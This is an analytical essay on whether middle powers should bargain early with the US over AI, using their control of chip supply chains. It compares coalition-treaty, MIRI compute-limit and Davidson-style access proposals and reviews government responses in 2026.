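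But *AI 2027* begins in mid-2025, when OpenBrain still has to buy most of those chips. In the story, Taiwan makes more than 80 percent of America's AI chips using Dutch machines, and neither the Taiwanese nor the Dutch government asks for anything in return. Kokotajlo and colleagues give good reasons why allies would be powerless by late 2027, but they don't explain why the allies would do so little in the two years before.

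## The case for securing agreements before the lead is decisive

In *AI 2027*, the allies demand a pause only when they have almost nothing left to trade. Several writers think real governments should bargain much earlier. Their argument has four premises:

1. Middle powers have enough leverage now to change what the leading state does.
2. This leverage will shrink as the leading state's AI improves.
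3. An agreement made now can still bind the leading state later.
4. The cost of acting now is bearable.

The case for early agreements depends on all four conditions holding. If middle powers' leverage isn't shrinking, their governments can wait until they know more about AI. If agreements can't last, signing one early achieves little.

### How well the premises hold up

Whether middle powers have enough leverage depends on what they want to change. They supply things the US would take years to replace, so they can plausibly ask for better access to AI models. Persuading the US to limit its own AI research is much harder. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, sees no way an American government would let other countries dictate its AI policy. He thinks foreign regulation worked best when few politicians were watching, as with the EU's data-protection law. American politicians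 now watch closely, and he doubts the EU could enforce its AI Act if the rules became a real burden on American companies. Middle powers may therefore have already missed the best time to influence American AI policy through regulation.

The second premise has better support. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) explains that export restrictions hurt immediately, but that buyers then stockpile, find substitutes and build their own supply chains. RAND's simulations also favoured early responses. The podcast High Variance, which interviewed Leicht, puts the time left to act at perhaps a few years.

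Leverage might not fall steadily, however. A country rushing to build chip plants and robot factories needs more foreign machinery for a while, so Dutch and Japanese suppliers could matter most to the US after an intelligence explosion has begun. But nobody would know when their leverage had peaked, and a government that waited for the peak could easily miss it.

The third premise is the weakest, because a state with a decisive lead could break most agreements, and devices such as kill switches are untested. An early agreement also has to last longer. Suppose Japan could get a US promise today that is worth 10 if kept and has a 40 percent chance of being kept, or one in three years that is worth 4 if kept and has a 60 percent chance. The early promise is worth 4 on average and the later one 2.4, so Japan should bargain now. Waiting would be better only if the early promise had less than a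 24 percent chance of being kept.

How much middle powers would give up depends on what the agreement demands. They would sacrifice fairly little by hosting an American data centre in return for access to models. Leicht thinks using control over chip supplies to halt AI development would be "economically suicidal", but that desperate governments might try it.

### A treaty that middle powers could start alone

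*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a paper from the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, proposes a treaty that could start without the US or China. The same group coined the term "Vassal's Wager" and offers the treaty as an alternative to it.

The treaty would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 percent of both world output and world population. Before that, governments could sign to show one another that they were willing to take part, without yet giving up much or provoking a superpower they were too weak to influence.

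Members would then restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the treaty, and imports of AI services from them. The treaty would also set red lines for AI research and specify a penalty for each, so a superpower would know in advance what would happen if it crossed one. The penalties would escalate from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. Every member would impose them at the same time, so the superpower's retaliation would fall on the whole group.

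In extreme cases, treaty members could treat dangerous AI research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence, but this claim is legally doubtful. The UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and governments that accept a right to strike first usually limit it to an attack that is about to happen. Middle powers also can't change the law for the US or China by signing a treaty among themselves.

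The eight countries below would meet both thresholds. The figures are approximate, for 2025, with output at market exchange rates.

| Country | Share of world output | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 4.3% | 1.0% |
| Japan | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| India | 3.5% | 17.8% |
| Britain | 3.4% | 0.8% |
| France | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Canada | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| South Korea | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Netherlands | 1.1% | 0.2% |
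| Total | 22.4% | 23.2% |

This group needs India. Without it, the other seven have only about 5 percent of the world's people, and they would have to recruit countries with as many people as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil, Bangladesh and Mexico combined. Indonesia and Pakistan have already joined China's AI organisation.

The margin on output is also thin, because the group's combined share would fall below 20 percent if the US persuaded any one of the five largest economies in the table to stay out. Adding the whole EU would raise the total to about 32 percent, but all 27 members must agree to EU sanctions.

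The proposal then relies on each new member putting the states outside at a greater disadvantage, until either superpower could badly weaken the other by joining. The paper admits that this depends on timing, because once a superpower believes superintelligence is within reach, it may accept even complete economic isolation for a chance of total victory.

### A treaty led by the US and China

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, propose that the US and China start and lead a halt, possibly for decades, and then bring in all other countries.

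MIRI's draft agreement would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10²⁴, so nobody could train another model on that scale. The draft would also restrict research into better algorithms. Anyone with more than 16 advanced Nvidia chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. MIRI's *Summary* compares 16 such chips to the computing cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

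Middle powers would give up a lot under the agreement. A Japanese company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need permission from both American and Chinese inspectors. An Executive Council, with only the US and China as members at first, would govern the agreement by consensus. In return, a middle power would be much safer from both a runaway AI and a decisive lead by either superpower, provided the agreement held.

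Scher and colleagues expect that the council might later admit states with "specific leverage over AI development". The Netherlands or Taiwan would have a good claim to a seat, but that claim would weaken once the world no longer needed their machines and factories.

The superpowers would need other countries' cooperation for the halt to last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both paused without stopping anyone else, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. MIRI proposes to attract other states by offering them access to supervised computing power, and to punish those that stay out by banning imports of their AI services and cutting off their supply of chips.

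Delay would make such a treaty harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls threefold every year. At that rate, a training run that needs 10²⁴ calculations today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years. It would then escape even monitoring unless the treaty had lowered its limits or stopped the research that makes training more efficient.

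MIRI accepts that governments don't yet have the political will for this, and suggests starting with smaller steps such as secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* raises the question of whether states would accept the necessary monitoring, and describes some of the same obstacles that defeated international control of atomic energy. The middle-power treaty is partly an answer to this problem, because it would combine inspection rules like MIRI's with economic pressure on the superpowers to accept them.

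### Helping the US while keeping China as an option

Forethought's Tom Davidson would use the same leverage very differently. In *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, he expects American companies to build superintelligence and recommends a two-stage plan for helping the US beat China.

In the first stage, middle powers would supply chips and diplomatic and military support. They would insist on the same commercial access to AI as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. They would also adopt American AI widely, so that the companies would lose a lot of revenue if Washington cut them off. (Caffarra's objection applies here, since wide adoption would hurt the customers in a cut-off too.)

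Leicht suggests making such deals with AI companies, because the US government can go back on a deal over an unrelated dispute. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he argues that a company with a data centre in Britain and a written promise of equal access would have its own reason to lobby Washington on Britain's behalf.

Middle powers need a credible alternative if they are to be more than "supplicants", in Davidson's word, and he thinks only China can provide one. If the US refused them access to its AI and China offered access to its own, they should be willing to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. The threat would work only if Chinese AI were nearly as good, Beijing were willing to share it, and the US believed its allies would switch. Taiwan could hardly make such a threat, since China claims its territory.

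Preparing the alternative could also cause the cut-off it is meant to prevent. Leicht's interviewer, Tom Reed, cited a Wired report that the June order came partly because Anthropic had given Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that US officials alleged had ties to China. Leicht expects Washington to examine such ties before letting foreign companies use the most restricted US models. A country could keep a weaker alternative, such as the ability to run Chinese open-weight models on its own computers, with less risk of provoking Washington.

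If the US still seemed likely to dominate everyone, middle powers would move to the second stage, asking for a pause and demanding that American superintelligence be unable to help crush them. Forethought thinks success at either stage would be enough, but warns that the longer governments wait, the less leverage they will have in the second.

In the comments on Davidson's post, one reader feared that playing both sides would lead to chaos, and another thought middle powers should fight for a long ban on AGI instead.

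Governments can't fully pursue both Davidson's plan and the coalition treaty, because the plan involves trading chipmaking machines to the US for access and the treaty involves withholding them. The choice depends largely on how likely they think the US is to lose control of superintelligence. Davidson's plan requires less sacrifice if they think the risk is low, but helping the US build superintelligence first makes little sense if they think the risk is high.

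### Pressure on members one by one

The US could punish some members of a coalition less than others. Suppose American tariffs cost each of eight members 2 units, and the US offers one of them an exemption and a trade deal worth another 3. That country gains 5 by leaving, and the other seven face the tariffs without it. Leicht therefore describes the treaty as having no way out and "great rewards for defection".

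The June 2026 cut-off showed how the US might do this with AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that the exemptions for trusted partners let Washington restore access selectively and so use it to reward political alignment.

Amadori, who helped write the treaty proposal, accepts that its first version didn't deal with this problem. He suggests very heavy penalties for members that leave. In the example, any penalty above 5 would work, but the threat of a penalty would also make governments less willing to join. Amadori thinks the coalition ultimately needs leaders who believe that even a successful American superintelligence would effectively dismantle their own states. Such leaders would be hard to buy off with a trade deal, but there may not be many of them.

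### Late awareness and rivalry

Governments may also realise too late that they need to act. Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* gives the example of the Biden administration's rules on exporting AI chips, which put countries into three tiers, with India in the second and the EU's members split between tiers. This threatened Indian data centres and joint European projects, yet the affected governments barely reacted at the highest level. The United Arab Emirates was an exception and negotiated a better deal.

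Leicht expected no single event to alert the others. He was partly wrong, since politicians across Europe immediately noticed the June 2026 cut-off. But they mostly called for national or European AI, and there was no joint demand for guaranteed access.

Governments will probably care most about AI when they have the least to bargain with. Scher and colleagues recommend having detailed proposals ready before leaders want them. This would shorten the negotiations, but it wouldn't bring back lost leverage.

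Middle powers are also trade rivals, and some distrust one another more than they distrust the US. GZERO Media's *Stuck in the middle?* (2026) says they want to reshape the global order but must first work out how to cooperate. MIRI's *The Coalition* argues that even enemies have joined forces against serious threats. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan, and the US and Iran both fought Islamic State in Iraq. But in both cases the threat was an army that was already attacking. A danger from future AI is easier to dismiss, especially for a government that expects to profit from AI before the danger arrives.

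### Bad terms and a faster race

An early agreement could fix terms that its members later regret. A middle power might trade its best asset for access to chatbots and find a few years later that it should have asked for robots or missile defences. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, warns that agreeing only on what is possible today could lock in rules that become obsolete as the technology changes, but he still thinks doing nothing would be worse.

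Regular reviews would help keep an early agreement up to date. MIRI's draft agreement schedules one every three years and lets its technical body change training limits much faster. But a review helps a weaker member only if that member still has something to bargain with by then. An early deal would be safer if it specified the rights a country needs, such as equal access to the best models at any given time, rather than access to a particular product.

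Bargaining early could also speed up the race. Davidson lists this as a drawback of his own plan, because governments that become aware of superintelligence may start racing to build it. The first stage of his plan would also give the US more chips and support. The coalition treaty could speed up the race too, because a superpower that expected sanctions might hurry to finish before they took hold. Amadori answers that sanctions could slow the superpowers' AI projects and give middle powers time to prepare military deterrence. That is possible, but it makes the treaty much more dangerous than a trade agreement.

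### What governments did in 2026

In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the old international order was not coming back. He argued that middle powers should act together because each negotiates from weakness when it deals alone with a much stronger state. He mentioned AI only briefly, saying that Canada was working with other democracies so it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies).

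President Trump answered the next day that "Canada lives because of the United States". Others doubted that Carney's idea would work. A commentary in International Policy Digest said that 60 states had joined an initiative by President Macron during Trump's first term, and that it had left little trace seven years later. The commentary called responsibility without capability "a thin reed". Canada's own trade dispute with Washington that summer supported Carney's point about negotiating alone, but Canada still went through it largely without partners.

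Britain has tried to include the superpowers. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a global AI agreement (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). On 30 November he said AI able to improve itself had "come a lot closer in recent months" (CNA, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). He proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to secure while Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

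Burnham's proposed compact would call for human ability to intervene in AI systems, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). These measures could reduce the danger of an accident in another country's laboratory, but they wouldn't guarantee anyone access to American models or stop the US from pulling ahead. The compact would therefore require much less of middle powers than the coalition treaty, but it would leave most of their dependence in place.

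Even this may be hard to achieve. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico report, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a very tight timetable. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government is putting the international agreement ahead of a domestic AI law, although members of parliament want stronger oversight at home. If the G20 talks stalled, Britain could end up with neither an agreement nor a law.

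The columnist Gideon Rachman is sceptical of middle-power cooperation in general. In his November column in The Straits Times, he describes smaller nations as already dangerously dependent and expects American and Chinese dominance of AI to make their problems worse. This challenges the first premise, since a country that relies on the US for its defence may not dare to use the leverage it has. Brookings also considers middle powers "already late". It concludes that no coalition of them could match American spending, but that their scattered national projects are unlikely to change much either.
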